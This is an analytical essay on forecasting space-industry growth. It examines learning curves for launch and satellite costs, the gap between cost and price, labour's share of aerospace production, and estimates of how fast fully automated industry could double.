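A space company that doubles its output has to find customers for twice as much hardware, and falling costs are the usual way to find them. Forecasters describe the fall with an experience curve, or Wright's law, after Theodore Wright, who proposed it in 1936:

cost = C0 × (Q/Q0)^(−b)

Q is everything the industry has produced so far, Q0 is the total at some starting date, C0 is the cost per unit at that date, and b measures how strongly cost responds. The learning rate is the percentage by which cost falls each time Q doubles:

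learning rate = 1 − 2^(−b)

If b is 0.344, then 2^(−0.344) is 0.788, so each doubling of cumulative production cuts the cost by 21.2%. A cost of $3,868 per kilogram would fall to $3,048 after one doubling, $2,402 after two and $357 after ten. Each doubling saves fewer dollars than the last and requires the industry to produce as much as it has in its entire history up to that point.

### Launch costs since 1960

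The figures in this example come from Terzi and Nicoli, who compiled data on 4,405 launches between 1960 and 2025 by more than 330 rocket configurations. They found that the average cost of putting a kilogram into low orbit fell from $87,023 to $3,868 in 2024 dollars, a drop of 21.2% for each doubling of cumulative payload. Nicoli told Choi, in *Rocket launch costs have dropped 96% since 1960*, that earlier studies considered what rockets cost but not how much they launched. A cheap rocket that rarely flies has little effect on an average that accounts for use.

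Their measure starts with the "unit flyaway cost", which covers manufacturing, overheads, continuing engineering, tooling and quality control, but not the research and development needed before the first vehicle is ready. This omission matters less the more the rocket carries over its lifetime. *Competition, Procurement and Learning-by-Doing in the Space Launch Industry* (Su, Yang and Sweeting, 2026) cites a projected development cost of $10 billion for Starship. That is $1,000 per kilogram if Starship launches 10,000 tonnes in total, and $10 per kilogram if it launches a million tonnes.

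Terzi and Nicoli then divide the total cost by the most that all the rockets could have carried to low orbit, even if some flew partly empty or went elsewhere. That capacity was about 4,900 tonnes in 2025, compared with the 3,194 tonnes of actual payload that McDowell counted. Dividing the same cost by McDowell's tonnage would raise the average from $3,868 to about $5,900 per kilogram.

The curve accounts for 79% of the variation in cost over the whole period and 95% since 2000, but its slope has changed. Cost fell by 17% per doubling during the Cold War and by about 44% afterwards. In a statistical test, the sharpest break came in 2010, when SpaceX first flew Falcon 9.

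The close fit since 2000 is weaker evidence of learning than it appears. A curve based only on the calendar date explains almost as much of the variation in cost as the experience curve does, at 91% since 2000 and 74% over the whole period. Cumulative payload and time rise together, so it is hard to tell from the data which of them brought costs down. If new technology would have arrived at the same pace regardless of how much was launched, launching twice as much would not make the next launch cheaper.

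Much of the decline in launch costs came from customers switching to cheaper rockets. Until 1995, switching accounted for all of the decline, while costs within families of related rockets rose. Since then, costs within families have also fallen, but switching has contributed more. Within a single family, cost falls by only 6% for each doubling of the total payload launched, or 8% since the Cold War. SpaceX already carries more than 80% of the world's mass to space, so customers can't save much more by switching to Falcon 9, and another large saving would require another new rocket.

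Reuse also lowers costs in a single step, rather than gradually as learning does. According to the National Academies' *Reusable Booster System* (2012), about 70% of the recurring cost of disposable rockets is hardware thrown away on each flight. If a reusable rocket used up a tenth as much hardware per flight, and its other costs stayed the same, its recurring cost would be 63% lower. At a learning rate of 21.2%, the same saving would take 4.2 doublings.

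### The forecasts for 2030 and 2040

The University of Cambridge's *Space cargo costs could fall more than 90% by 2040* gives Terzi and Nicoli's central forecasts as $1,569 per kilogram in 2030 and $273 in 2040. If costs fall 21.2% with each doubling of cumulative payload, reaching $1,569 would take 3.8 doublings, reaching $300 would take 10.7, and reaching $273 would take 11.1.

That would require launching about 560,000 tonnes between 2026 and 2030, an average of 35 times the 2025 tonnage each year, and nearly 100 million tonnes by 2040. These figures use McDowell's all-time total of 43,669 tonnes as a rough starting point.

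In Terzi and Nicoli's central scenario, payload grows by 13.3% a year, its average rate since 2010, and reaches 9,100 tonnes a year in 2030 and 32,000 in 2040. If cumulative payload grows at the same rate, it doubles only 0.9 times by 2030 and 2.7 times by 2040. Their forecast costs are so low because they use the higher learning rate since 2010, which their figures imply is about 63% per doubling. The table shows the costs that the same payload growth would produce at other learning rates.

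| Learning rate | Cost per kg in 2030 | Cost per kg in 2040 |
|---|---|---|
| 21.2% (1960 to 2025) | $3,100 | $2,000 |
| 44% (since the Cold War) | $2,300 | $810 |
| About 63% (implied by the forecasts) | $1,569 | $273 |

The 2040 forecast varies more than sevenfold depending on the slope chosen, and the steepest slope is based on a short span of data. By McDowell's and Eurospace's counts of actual payload, the cumulative total grew by only about 50% between 2010 and 2025. Terzi and Nicoli's measure of capacity probably grew more, but the forecast still takes a trend observed over very few doublings and extends it over another 2.7 doublings.

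They tested their method by fitting the curve to data up to 2015 and forecasting the next ten years, and found that it tended to underestimate how far costs would fall. That counts in the method's favour, but SpaceX made reuse routine during those years, and the switch to reusable boosters can happen only once. The next comparable step is Starship, for which Terzi and Nicoli cite an initial cost of around $1,000 per kilogram if it is fully reusable. The 2030 forecast is therefore plausible if Starship carries most of the world's payload by then, and doubtful otherwise.

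### Satellites and rocket engines

Evidence about satellites is much thinner, mainly because manufacturers have rarely built many of the same kind. The Aerospace Corporation (2021) identifies only one mass-produced large constellation before 2014, the satellite-telephone network Iridium. Manufacturers built 98 satellites for it in the 1990s and another 81 later.

Welsh and York (2013), in *Learning Curve Analysis of Small Data Sets*, used a US database of spacecraft costs to look for learning in the production of satellite buses, the main bodies that carry the power, propulsion and control systems. Only six programmes had more than one usable data point, and each of those had two. Together they covered 55 satellites, most of them built at one or two a year. In individual programmes, the change in cost per doubling of cumulative production ranged from a 13% fall to a 76% rise. Combining the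 programmes and adjusting for interruptions in production gave a learning rate of 9 to 13%.

Cost estimators often use rules of thumb for learning rates. Brown and Anderson (2018), in *Learning Rate Sensitivity Model*, report guidelines from 1994 that assume a rate of 5% for up to ten satellites, 10% for 11 to 50, and 15% for larger batches. They say that small batches give manufacturers little reason to reduce unit costs, and that long gaps between satellites tend to reduce learning. For a generic constellation of 500 satellites, their model estimates a total cost of $43 billion with no learning, $24.7 billion at a 5% learning rate, and $8.7 billion at 15%.

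Brown and Anderson's comparison with other industries gives little reason to trust any single learning rate. A survey of more than 100 manufacturing processes found that the most common rate was about 19%, but results ranged from a 46% fall in cost to an 8% rise, for Lockheed's L-1011 airliner. Brown and Anderson also note that costs usually fall more slowly with experience on automated production lines, because there is less manual work to improve, although these lines may be cheaper from the start.

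A 1982 article in *Space Solar Power Review* gives typical learning rates of 10% for rocket engines and 12 to 15% for structures and mechanical systems. It treats the production rate as a separate effect and reports that costs in some industries fell by about 30% each time the rate doubled. This effect helped explain why consumer electronics cost less than 1% as much as comparable spacecraft electronics. A constellation builder could benefit from both learning and faster production, but adding the production-rate effect to a learning rate that already includes it would count some savings twice.

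| Product | Fall in cost per doubling | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Launch, all rockets | 21.2% | 4,405 launches |
| Launch, within one rocket family | 6–8% | The same launches |
| Satellite buses | 9–13% | 55 satellites in six programmes |
| Satellites in batches of more than 50 | 15% | Estimators' guideline from 1994 |
| Rocket engines | 10% | Estimators' rule of thumb from 1982 |
| Structures and mechanical systems | 12–15% | Estimators' rule of thumb from 1982 |

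Even recent research relies on assumptions. Su and colleagues had no direct data on companies' launch costs, so they assumed a 15% learning rate based on NASA's estimates for aerospace. They also assumed that a rocket maker loses half its know-how in a year without launches, a loss that the basic experience curve leaves out. *Economics of In-Space Industry and Competitiveness of Lunar-Derived Rocket Propellant* (2023) assumes 25% for industry in space and calls this conservative, because a new industry has more to learn. Over ten doublings, a 25% learning rate would reduce cost to 6% of its starting level, and a 10% rate would reduce it to 35%. SpaceX has launched more than 10,000 Starlink satellites, which could provide much better evidence, but none of these satellite estimates includes them.

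### Cost and price

Cost is what a company spends on a launch, and price is what its customer pays. When a company becomes more efficient, competition may force it to lower its prices, but a company with few competitors can keep the savings as profit.

The prices NASA pays for launches have not generally fallen. Moon Kim, a NASA analyst, examined the agency's internal records instead of the prices that launch companies advertise. *Counting Stars and Costs* (Kim, 2024) describes the approach, and Space Insider's *Study Finds NASA Launch Costs Are Rising, Defying Market Assumptions* gives the results of the version published in 2025. Across 88 uncrewed missions launched between 1996 and 2024, the price NASA paid per kilogram rose by 2.82% a year after inflation, a rate that would more than double the price over the period. Kim found no significant change in the trend after a new provider entered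 NASA's market in 2016.

NASA paid an average of $152,000 per kilogram, about 39 times Terzi and Nicoli's average cost for 2025. The two figures are not directly comparable, because Kim divided the cost of a launch by the mass of the spacecraft, whereas Terzi and Nicoli divided it by the most the rocket could carry to low orbit. A small probe going to another planet may need a whole rocket, so its price per kilogram is very high. NASA also pays for extra safety checks and customisation. These differences help explain why NASA's price was high more than why it rose, because Kim's statistical models adjusted for differences between missions.

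Kim suggests that launch companies' costs may have risen, or that the companies kept their savings. Only four American companies were actively selling launches in 2024, and NASA can't easily delay a mission to wait for a better price. The amount paid directly to launch companies rose even faster, by 4% a year, so NASA's internal overheads do not explain the increase. By contrast, prices for routine cargo flights to the International Space Station fell by 1.9% a year between 2012 and 2022. Standard payloads and repeated flights seem to make savings easier to achieve or negotiate.

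SpaceX's advertised prices point to a similar gap. *Towards a future space-based, highly scalable AI infrastructure system design* (2025), a Google study, found that these prices fell by about 20% each time the total mass SpaceX had launched doubled (18 to 24%, depending on the data used). Its curve runs from at least $30,000 per kilogram on Falcon 1, the company's first rocket, to about $1,800 on the much larger Falcon Heavy, when SpaceX had launched around 400 tonnes in total. By BryceTech's count, SpaceX launched another 4,000 tonnes in 2024 and 2025 alone. Continuing the curve to the end of 2025 would put the price below about $830, but the study gives $3,600 as the current price on Falcon 9. The rockets differ, so the comparison is imperfect, but it gives no sign that prices kept following the curve.

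The study projects a price below $200 by about 2035 if SpaceX launches another 370,000 tonnes, which would take roughly 180 Starship flights a year. That tonnage depends heavily on the assumption that SpaceX had launched 400 tonnes when the price was $1,800. If the price were instead $1,800 at the end of 2025, when the company had launched more than ten times as much, the same fall would take over four million tonnes.

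The study also cites estimates that SpaceX's profit margin is as high as 75%. At that margin, a Falcon 9 launch with an advertised price of $67 million would cost the company only $17 million. SpaceX can launch its Starlink satellites at cost, but a rival satellite company has to pay the advertised price. Falling costs might therefore lead to rapid growth in SpaceX's own constellations and much slower growth elsewhere.

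### Why a learning rate is not a doubling time

A learning rate is the percentage by which cost falls each time cumulative output doubles, so the speed of the decline also depends on how quickly output doubles. Solar panels have nearly the same learning rate as launch, 20.2%. According to Terzi and Nicoli, solar prices fell by 99.8% between 1975 and 2023, while launch costs fell by 85.3%. Solar prices fell further because the industry's cumulative output grew far more.

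To turn a learning rate into a growth forecast, a forecaster also needs to know how demand responds to cost. Economists measure this with the elasticity of demand, written here as e, which is roughly the percentage by which yearly sales rise when the price falls by 1%. If launch companies pass on all their savings and nothing else affects demand, yearly launches are proportional to cost^(−e). Substituting the experience curve gives

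yearly launches ∝ Q^(b × e)

where Q is still everything launched so far. Growth is steady only if b × e equals 1. With b at 0.344, e has to be 2.9, so a 1% fall in cost must bring about 2.9% more mass. If demand responds less, each doubling takes longer than the one before. The table starts from McDowell's 43,669 tonnes launched in total and 3,194 tonnes a year, with the same 21.2% learning rate in every row.

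| Elasticity of demand | First doubling of the total | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 12 years | 19 years | 30 years |
| 2 | 11 years | 13 years | 16 years |
| 2.9 | 9.5 years | 9.5 years | 9.5 years |
| 4 | 8 years | 6 years | 5 years |

The price elasticity of demand for launches is hard to measure. Gaetani and Whalley attribute a sizable expansion of the launch industry to lower costs, and report that the number of working satellites rose from 3,371 in 2020 to 11,539 in 2024. But most of the new satellites were Starlinks, so the increase mainly reflects one company's decision to build a network and is weak evidence of how many other buyers would respond to another price cut.

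Terzi and Nicoli's forecasts do not model demand. In their central scenario, cost falls by a factor of 14 by 2040 while yearly payload grows only 6.5-fold. Multiplying cost by capacity gives world launch spending of about $19 billion in 2025 but less than $9 billion in 2040. Spending could fall this way if people found few new uses for cheap launches. Otherwise, either payload would grow faster or costs would fall less than forecast.

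Demand also depends on the cost of satellites. If launch made up 30% of a satellite project's cost, cutting launch costs by 90% would reduce the total by only 27%, unless the satellite also became cheaper. The uncertain learning rates for satellites may therefore matter as much to future demand as the better-measured learning rate for launch.

No experience curve can continue through the 55.5 doublings between today's launches and a Dyson swarm. If costs fell 21.2% with each doubling, launch would eventually cost less than one cent per kilogram. The Google study estimates that Starship's fuel alone costs about $8 per kilogram of payload, and the curve would reach that level after 26 doublings. Growth beyond that would need cheaper fuel, a different way of launching, or factories in space. In a fully automated economy that reinvests its output, customers would matter less, and learning would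 speed up growth mainly by reducing the machinery needed to make more machinery.

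## How much of rocket and satellite production is human labour

AI and robots could cut costs faster than experience does, but replacing workers can't save more than companies now pay for them. In official US statistics, a rocket manufacturer's own staff account for roughly a third of its costs. Including its suppliers' workers raises the share to about 70%.

### Labour's share in the official figures

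The US government classifies manufacturers under a system called NAICS. Code 336414 covers companies that make complete guided missiles and space vehicles, and 336415 covers companies that make their engines. The industry profiles *NAICS 336414* and *NAICS 336415* combine yearly Census Bureau surveys with the 2002 input-output table from the Bureau of Economic Analysis (BEA).

| | Missiles and space vehicles | Engines |
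|---|---|---|
| Employees, 2006 | 46,000 | 14,500 |
| Share of employees who are production workers, 2006 | 33% | 32% |
| Sales per employee, 2006 | $293,000 | $232,000 |
| Payroll as a share of sales, 1997–2006 | 21–28% | 31–45% |
| Production workers' wages as a share of sales, 2006 | 8% | 8% |
| Compensation as a share of all inputs, 2002 | 31% | 50% |

Compensation is higher than payroll mainly because it includes pensions, health insurance and other benefits. The 50% figure also covers makers of other missile and spacecraft parts, which BEA groups with engine makers.

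In the table, only 8% of sales goes to production workers. Most of the labour cost is for engineers, managers, buyers and office staff, some of whom design new products instead of building existing ones. In 2002, research and development brought in 20% of engine makers' product sales. A factory doesn't need twice as many designers to build twice as many copies of the same engine.

These figures are old. SpaceX was founded in 2002 and did not yet reuse rockets in 2006. But the limited newer evidence suggests a similar labour share. Mewayz's *NAICS 336414*, an undated page that gives no source, lists $5.2 billion of payroll and $19.5 billion of receipts for missile and space vehicle makers, which puts payroll at 27% of receipts. For the whole US space economy in 2021, BEA (2023) reports $51.1 billion of private compensation and $211.6 billion of gross output, which puts compensation at 24%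 of output. Labour's share of private output is somewhat higher, because the output figure includes government activity.

No comparable figure exists for satellites. IBISWorld's *Space Vehicle & Missile Manufacturing in the US* notes that the missile and space vehicle industry does not produce them. Official statistics group satellite makers with manufacturers of broadcasting and wireless equipment, so the labour share in a satellite factory could be quite different.

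### Labour in bought parts, and the limit on savings

A rocket maker also pays for labour when it buys parts and services. The purchases listed in BEA's 2002 table make up 61% of a vehicle maker's inputs. Some of them paid for work barely different from that of the company's own staff: 9% went to head offices, 6% to outside designers and engineers, and 3% to employment agencies.

The rest of the labour cost is the wages of people further up the supply chain, who make valves, chips and forgings. *Past Automation and Future A.I.* (Jones and Tonetti, 2026) puts labour's share of US GDP at around two-thirds. If two-thirds of what a vehicle maker spends on purchases eventually pays for labour, purchases add 41 percentage points to the 31% for its own labour, for a total of 72%. This is a rough estimate, since some parts are imported and aerospace suppliers may employ more people than average.

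Let s be labour's share of cost. If labour became free and nothing else changed, cost would fall to 1 − s of its present level, so it would fall by at most a factor of

1 / (1 − s)

| Labour that becomes free | s | Largest fall in cost |
|---|---|---|
| Production workers at the vehicle maker | 8% | 1.09-fold |
| All staff at the vehicle maker | 31% | 1.4-fold |
| All staff at an engine or parts maker | 50% | 2-fold |
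| All staff at the vehicle maker and its suppliers | 72% | 3.6-fold |

Robots cost money to build and run, so the real saving would be smaller. Even the largest of these factors would only reduce Terzi and Nicoli's average launch cost from $3,868 to about $1,100 per kilogram, close to the initial cost they cite for a fully reusable Starship. Full reuse could therefore save about as much as making labour free throughout the supply chain.

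The limit is less strict over longer periods, because the 28% that is not labour includes payments for the use of machines and buildings, which workers also made. As companies replaced their equipment with robot-built equipment, the remaining costs would also fall. How soon they fell would depend on how fast companies could replace the machines.

### Which work people still do

The best official evidence on what tasks workers do is a 2006 breakdown of jobs in American aerospace manufacturing, which includes aircraft. About 20% of employees were engineers, including software engineers. Assemblers made up 6.7%, mechanics 4.4%, machinists 3.8%, and inspectors and testers 3.5%. Another 1.1% operated computer-controlled machine tools, which suggests that machines already did some of the cutting and shaping.

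Assembly is harder to automate than cutting metal. Workers thread wire harnesses (bundles of cables) through a frame, and cables are hard for robots to handle because they bend. During integration, workers join finished parts such as tanks, engines and electronics, and when something doesn't fit, they have to find out why. Inspectors then look for defects, and technicians connect the hardware to test equipment and interpret odd results. When a factory builds only a few of each design, programming robots for these jobs may cost more than it saves.

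Automation makes much more sense in high-rate satellite factories because they repeat the same job thousands of times. SpaceX's Redmond factory averaged about 70 Starlink satellites a week between December 2025 and April 2026, or one every 2.4 hours, according to GeekWire's *SpaceX is churning out 70 Starlink satellites a week in Redmond*. Amazon's factory in nearby Kirkland went from one satellite a month to "tens" a week in a little over a year. These rates don't measure how much of the work robots do, because a company can also speed up a line by simplifying the satellite, adding workstations or hiring more people.

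Output per worker would be better evidence, but SpaceX does not disclose how many of its 22,000 employees work in Redmond. If all 22,000 built satellites, the factory's current rate would be one satellite a year for every six workers. Actual output per worker must be far higher, since the 22,000 include people who build and launch rockets or work on AI.

SpaceX's revenue in 2025 was about $850,000 per employee, compared with $293,000 for vehicle makers in 2006, or roughly $470,000 in 2025 dollars. Revenue per employee is a poor measure of SpaceX's factory productivity, because 61% of the revenue came from the business built around Starlink, mostly from subscriptions. Mass launched per employee is a slightly better measure. SpaceX reports launching 2,213 tonnes in 2025, which is 100 kg per employee, but reusing rocket parts raises that figure without any change in how people work.

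### Machines, test stands and materials

Free labour would let a factory hire as many workers as it could use, but the factory would also need machine tools, test stands and materials. Suppose an engine factory has enough staff to assemble 100 engines a year, forgings for 120, machine tools to cut parts for 150, and a test stand that can fire 200. If only its labour grew, output would rise to 120 engines a year, where the supply of forgings would limit it.

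With unlimited free labour, output rises only from 100 engines to 120. More forgings would raise it to 150, and more machine tools to 200. To go beyond 200, the company has to build another test stand. If it takes two years to double the supply of forgings, machine tools and test stands, output will double every two years at best, even if assembly costs nothing.

A company could get more from its existing machines by running them longer. Production workers at US vehicle makers averaged about 2,000 hours each in 2006, out of the 8,760 hours in a year. In a factory with one shift a day, robots working around the clock could run the machines for more than four times as many hours. A factory that already ran day and night would gain very little. The extra output would also require more materials, and materials cost vehicle makers the equivalent of 41% of sales in 2006.

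SpaceX's accounts give some idea of how much equipment a company needs to expand. Its rocket business invested $3.8 billion in 2025, five times the $757 million depreciation of its existing equipment. SpaceX attributes the increase in investment from 2024 mainly to launch sites for Starship. In 2006, by contrast, vehicle makers invested only 3% of their sales revenue. Their industry had been shrinking for years, so they had little reason to build new plants.

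That decline also shows that labour is not always what limits output. Between 1991 and 2006, employment at US vehicle makers fell by two-thirds, and sales fell from $23.4 billion to $13.5 billion before adjusting for inflation. The federal government bought 88% of the industry's output in 2002. Free labour would have made missiles and rockets cheaper in those years, but output would have risen only if the government had ordered more.

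### Could AI-directed workers raise output tenfold?

Forethought estimates a tenfold increase for the stage when AI directs human workers. It multiplies a doubling from more productive workers, a tripling from better-run organisations, and another doubling from office workers who move into manual jobs, then rounds the result from 12 down to 10.

The first factor rests on studies of mostly manual jobs, in which the very best workers produce 1.5 to 2 times as much as the average. Forethought assumes that AI coaching could bring most people near that level, and perhaps beyond it. Aerospace probably has less room for improvement. In 2002, vehicle makers paid production workers $32.11 an hour, 2.7 times the average for all manufacturing, so they could presumably choose skilled people. This is weak evidence, because high pay may also reflect union agreements and government contracts. Even if coaching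 made production workers twice as productive, the company would save only half of their wages, or 4% of sales.

For the second factor, Forethought relies on differences in productivity between companies. A company two standard deviations above average is 1.7 to 3.7 times as productive as an average one. But SpaceX already launches most of the mass, so making every other launch company as productive as SpaceX would raise the industry's average only slightly. A threefold gain would require SpaceX itself to become much more productive.

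SpaceX's suppliers may have more room to improve. SpaceX says in its prospectus that it brought its first large AI data centre online in 122 days, compared with an industry benchmark of about two years for a smaller one on an empty site. The prospectus is not a neutral source, and SpaceX reused the shell of an existing factory. Even so, the gap is large enough to suggest that ordinary construction companies could work much faster.

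The third factor looks too low for aerospace. Two-thirds of the employees at vehicle makers are not production workers, so if all of them moved to the factory floor, the number of production workers would triple. They would need training and machines to work on. Adding evening and night shifts would make enough machines available in factories that now close after one shift.

A tenfold increase seems too high for rockets and satellites. There are enough extra workers, but the threefold gain from better management is doubtful in an industry that one company dominates. Machines and materials also limit how much the two factors that concern workers can raise output.

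### Weak links

Jones and Tonetti give a general version of this objection. They model production as a set of tasks that all have to be done, and call the tasks that hold back the rest "weak links". An unlimited supply of one task therefore raises output by only a limited amount. Rocket production, for example, would still need welding even if software were free and perfect.

How much the remaining tasks hold back output depends on how easily producers can use more of one task to make up for less of another. Economists measure this with the elasticity of substitution, σ. At zero, producers need tasks in fixed proportions, like four wheels for each car. At one, no task is essential. If tasks with a share s of total cost became unlimited and everything else stayed the same, output would multiply by

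(1 / (1 − s))^(σ / (1 − σ))

At σ = 1/2, the value Jones and Tonetti prefer, the exponent is 1 and the formula is the same as the limit on cost savings. The table shows how sensitive the result is to σ.

| Tasks that become unlimited | σ = 1/4 | σ = 1/2 | σ = 3/4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| All office and other cognitive work (a third of GDP) | 1.14-fold | 1.5-fold | 3.4-fold |
| All labour at a vehicle maker and its suppliers (72% of cost) | 1.5-fold | 3.6-fold | 46-fold |
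| 95% of all tasks | 2.7-fold | 20-fold | 8,000-fold |

The evidence favours the lower values. Studies of how readily companies substitute capital for labour typically find an elasticity of about one half. Jones and Tonetti add that the share of US income paid for computers and other information technology has fallen from 4.3% to 3.0% since 2000, even though computing power has grown enormously. If computers could easily have replaced other inputs, that share should have risen.

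We can check the tenfold estimate with the same model. Suppose better coaching and new recruits quadruple the effective labour at a vehicle maker and its suppliers, while the amount of equipment stays the same. At σ = 1/2, output rises only 2.2-fold. If better management then triples the output from the same labour and equipment, the total gain is 6.5-fold. If it raises that output by only 50%, the total gain is 3.3-fold. The gap between tenfold and 3.3-fold is only 1.6 doublings, which matters little in a long forecast.

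The formula assumes that people do no more of the remaining tasks than before, but Binder points out that workers whose jobs AI had taken over could move to those tasks. Inspectors and testers are 3.5% of the aerospace workforce. If theirs were the last human job and everyone else retrained for it, the industry could inspect up to 29 times as much hardware (4.8 doublings), though it would need many more test stands.

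Jones and Tonetti also simulate the future and find that growth speeds up slowly. Output is only 4% higher in 2040 than it would have been at a constant growth rate, and 19% higher in 2060. They call the numbers very preliminary, partly because they used ChatGPT to estimate which tasks companies had automated in the past. The simulation also starts from the historical pace of automation, at which machines take over roughly 2% of the remaining human tasks each year. At that rate, automating half of them takes about 35 years. The forecast is reasonable if AI continues that trend, but it is of little use if robots learn to do nearly all physical work within a decade.

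If machines can do every task, no human weak link remains. Jones and Tonetti accept this, and in their model full automation eventually leads to explosive growth. Their disagreement with Forethought is therefore about whether and when the last few tasks will be automated. Jones and Tonetti expect people to keep doing some jobs for at least several decades, such as teaching kindergarten, playing professional sports and rewiring renovated buildings. Forethought expects robots to eventually outperform the best manual workers at everything, since the human body shows that such physical skill is possible.

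Space manufacturing is a relatively favourable case for full automation because satellite operators, unlike parents choosing a teacher, have no reason to care whether a human did the work. The remaining obstacles are mostly technical, like threading wiring harnesses, or legal, like rules that require a person to approve a launch. But suppliers would have to be automated too. A rocket factory with no workers that bought its valves from a company that still needed workers could grow only as fast as that company could hire. Even if the whole supply chain needed no human labour, growth would still depend on how quickly the machines could build more machines.

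## How fast fully automated industry could reproduce itself with present methods

Forethought's research note of May 2025 and Binder's 2026 calculations with US industrial statistics both estimate that fully automated industry, using otherwise present-day technology, could double in about a year. Projections of space industry usually take their doubling time from one of these two sources. The sources are not fully independent, because Forethought credits Binder and Constantin Arnscheidt with suggesting the first of its two methods, but they handle the data differently and leave out different things.

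### What factories make and what they are worth

Forethought's first estimate starts from the idea that a factory worth $1 billion, making $1 billion of new equipment a year, could produce the equivalent of a second factory in a year. In general,

doubling time ≈ value of physical capital ÷ value added per year

Value added is what a factory's output sells for, minus the cost of the materials and services it buys. American manufacturers added $2.6 trillion of value in 2022 using $5.4 trillion of buildings and equipment. At that rate, they add value equal to that of their buildings and equipment in 2.1 years.

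Forethought makes two errors here, neither of which affects the result of two years. It writes the formula as value added divided by capital, which would give about six months, but its worked examples correctly divide capital by value added. It also gives both amounts in billions instead of trillions. All private buildings and equipment in the US are worth about $27 trillion in the official statistics that Binder uses, so manufacturers must own trillions of dollars' worth.

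Strictly, 2.1 years is a payback time, the time the factories need to produce as much value as they took to build. Doubling would take only 1.4 years if each new machine immediately started helping to make the next. But if a tenth of the machines wore out each year, the growth rate would fall from 0.48 to 0.38 a year and the doubling time would rise to 1.8 years. These two effects nearly cancel, so two years is a reasonable estimate of the doubling time from these data.

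Forethought then adjusts its two-year doubling time. Human labour accounts for roughly half the cost of producing capital, and robots would cost something too, but Forethought expects round-the-clock operation to more than make up for that. It treats factory construction time as a small factor. It then supposes that better management by AI would cut the doubling time by a factor of two to four, giving six to twelve months, which it reports as "roughly 1 year or less". The reduction to one year therefore comes almost entirely from a guess about management.

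The $5.4 trillion also excludes the mines, power stations and roads that factories need. The output data, meanwhile, include food, medicine and other goods that can't be used to build a factory, and these make up a large part of manufacturing output.

### How soon a robot pays for itself

The second estimate assumes that humanoid robots as capable as people become available tomorrow, with unlimited AI to control them. American manual workers earn about $40,000 a year. Forethought multiplies this by three because robots can work day and night, and by two because AI control would make them as productive as the best human workers. Each robot would then do $240,000 of work a year. At a price of $100,000, it would pay for itself in five months.

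That is too fast for the whole industry, because the price of a robot includes only a small part of the cost of the factory that made it. A manufacturer might spread the cost of a factory over ten years of production. But to double the number of robots in one year, the industry has to build the extra factories within that year, so each robot's share of factory costs rises tenfold. With a two-year doubling time, it rises fivefold. Building factories unusually quickly also costs more. For these reasons, Forethought lengthens its estimate to between one and two years.

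The right correction depends on how much of a robot's price pays for the factory, a share Forethought does not give. If that share is f and the doubling time is d years, a robot covers its own cost and its part of the new factories when

$240,000 × d = $100,000 × (1 − f + f × 10/d)

The solution is about 10 months if f is 10%, 15 months if it is 30%, and two years if the factory accounts for the whole price. Forethought's range is therefore reasonable for most values of f. Forethought then halves the result, because it assumes that half the cost of a robot is human office work that AI could do almost for free, and again arrives at about a year or less.

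The $240,000 figure is harder to defend, because a robot can earn that much only while labour is scarce. Once robots are plentiful, competition will push the price of their work down towards the cost of running them, and each robot will take longer to pay for itself. The payback time is therefore a poor guide to how fast an economy full of robots would grow, though it is good evidence that companies would rush to buy the first ones. Binder calculates that a $30,000 robot replacing a worker paid $30 an hour could pay for itself in six weeks, but that the economy would still need about a year to double. Forethought also puts less weight on this method than on the first.

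Forethought estimates in the summary of its online version that automated industry could replicate itself about once a year, but in the appendix it puts initial doubling times at "a few years". It supports the longer estimate with solar panels, smartphones and electric cars, which have doubled about every two years, although their makers could draw on a much larger economy for materials and machines. At three years per doubling instead of one, reaching a Dyson swarm would take 167 years instead of 56.

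### The Von Neumann growth rate, worked by hand

Binder's method includes the suppliers and does not depend on what a robot can earn. It calculates the Von Neumann growth rate, the fastest steady rate at which an economy can grow if it reinvests everything it makes. A hypothetical economy with two industries and no human workers shows how the calculation works.

| Industry | Yearly output | Machines it needs | Steel it uses each year |
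|---|---|---|---|
| Machine works | 100 machines | 100 | 100 tonnes |
| Steelworks | 100 tonnes of steel | 150 | none |

The economy has 250 machines and makes 100 more each year. If 10% of its machines wear out annually, 25 of the new ones are replacements and 75 are additions. The growth rate is

λ = 75 ÷ 250 = 0.30 a year

and the doubling time is 2.3 years. To keep growing at this rate, the economy has to keep 40% of its machines in the machine works and 60% in the steelworks. With more in the steelworks, some of the steel would go unused. With more in the machine works, there wouldn't be enough steel.

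Growth is three times slower when the steelworks is included than when only the machine works is counted. In the machine works, 100 machines make 100 machines a year. After subtracting 10% for wear, the machine works alone would have a growth rate of 0.90 a year and a doubling time of nine months.

In this example, improving the steelworks helps more than improving the machine works, because more of the machines are in the steelworks. If the machine works needed half as many machines for the same output, the economy would need 200 in total and λ would rise to 0.40. If the steelworks needed half as many, the total would be 175 and λ would be 0.47.

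For many industries, the same calculation becomes

x = A·x + D·x + λ·B·x

where x is a list of every industry's output. A·x is what the industries use up, such as steel and electricity, and D·x replaces worn-out equipment. B is the equipment and buildings each industry needs per dollar of yearly output, so λ·B·x is the new capital required for growth at rate λ. A computer finds the λ at which the two sides balance, along with the mix of industries that makes it possible. Nothing goes to consumers, since the economy reinvests all its output.

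### The result for 398 industries

Binder takes A from the US government's 2017 input-output tables, which cover 398 industries, and B and D from official records of equipment, buildings and wear. The calculation also includes about $7 trillion of roads, water systems and public power utilities that private companies rely on but don't own.

The economist Wassily Leontief developed input-output analysis in the 1930s. Binder notes that in 1945 Leontief used it to project how much steel the US would need in 1950, and came within a couple of percentage points. This suggests that industries' requirements stay fairly stable over five years, although a fully automated economy would be a much larger change than the one Leontief had to predict.

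The table gives Binder's growth rates per year, with doubling times in brackets.

| How fully plants run | Free labour | Robots and computing at central costs | Robots and computing ten times dearer |
|---|---|---|---|
| As at present | 0.61 (14 months) | 0.56 (15 months) | 0.33 (25 months) |
| At full capacity during present shifts | 0.77 (11 months) | 0.72 (12 months) | 0.42 (20 months) |
| Round the clock, with stops for maintenance | 0.85 (10 months) | 0.79 (11 months) | 0.46 (18 months) |
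| Every hour of the year | 1.38 (6 months) | 1.26 (7 months) | 0.69 (12 months) |

At the central cost estimates, the economy doubles in 15 months if plants run as they do now, and in 10.5 months if they run round the clock. Binder expects a robot economy to do a little better than that, because robots could change tools and make repairs faster than people. Running every hour of the year is only a theoretical limit.

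These rates apply to an economy with a very different mix of industries from today's. Construction would rise from 4.7% to 19.5% of output, machinery from 1.1% to 17.1%, and basic metals from 0.6% to 6.7%. Today's economy would need several years to change its mix, and construction delays and consumption would slow its growth further.

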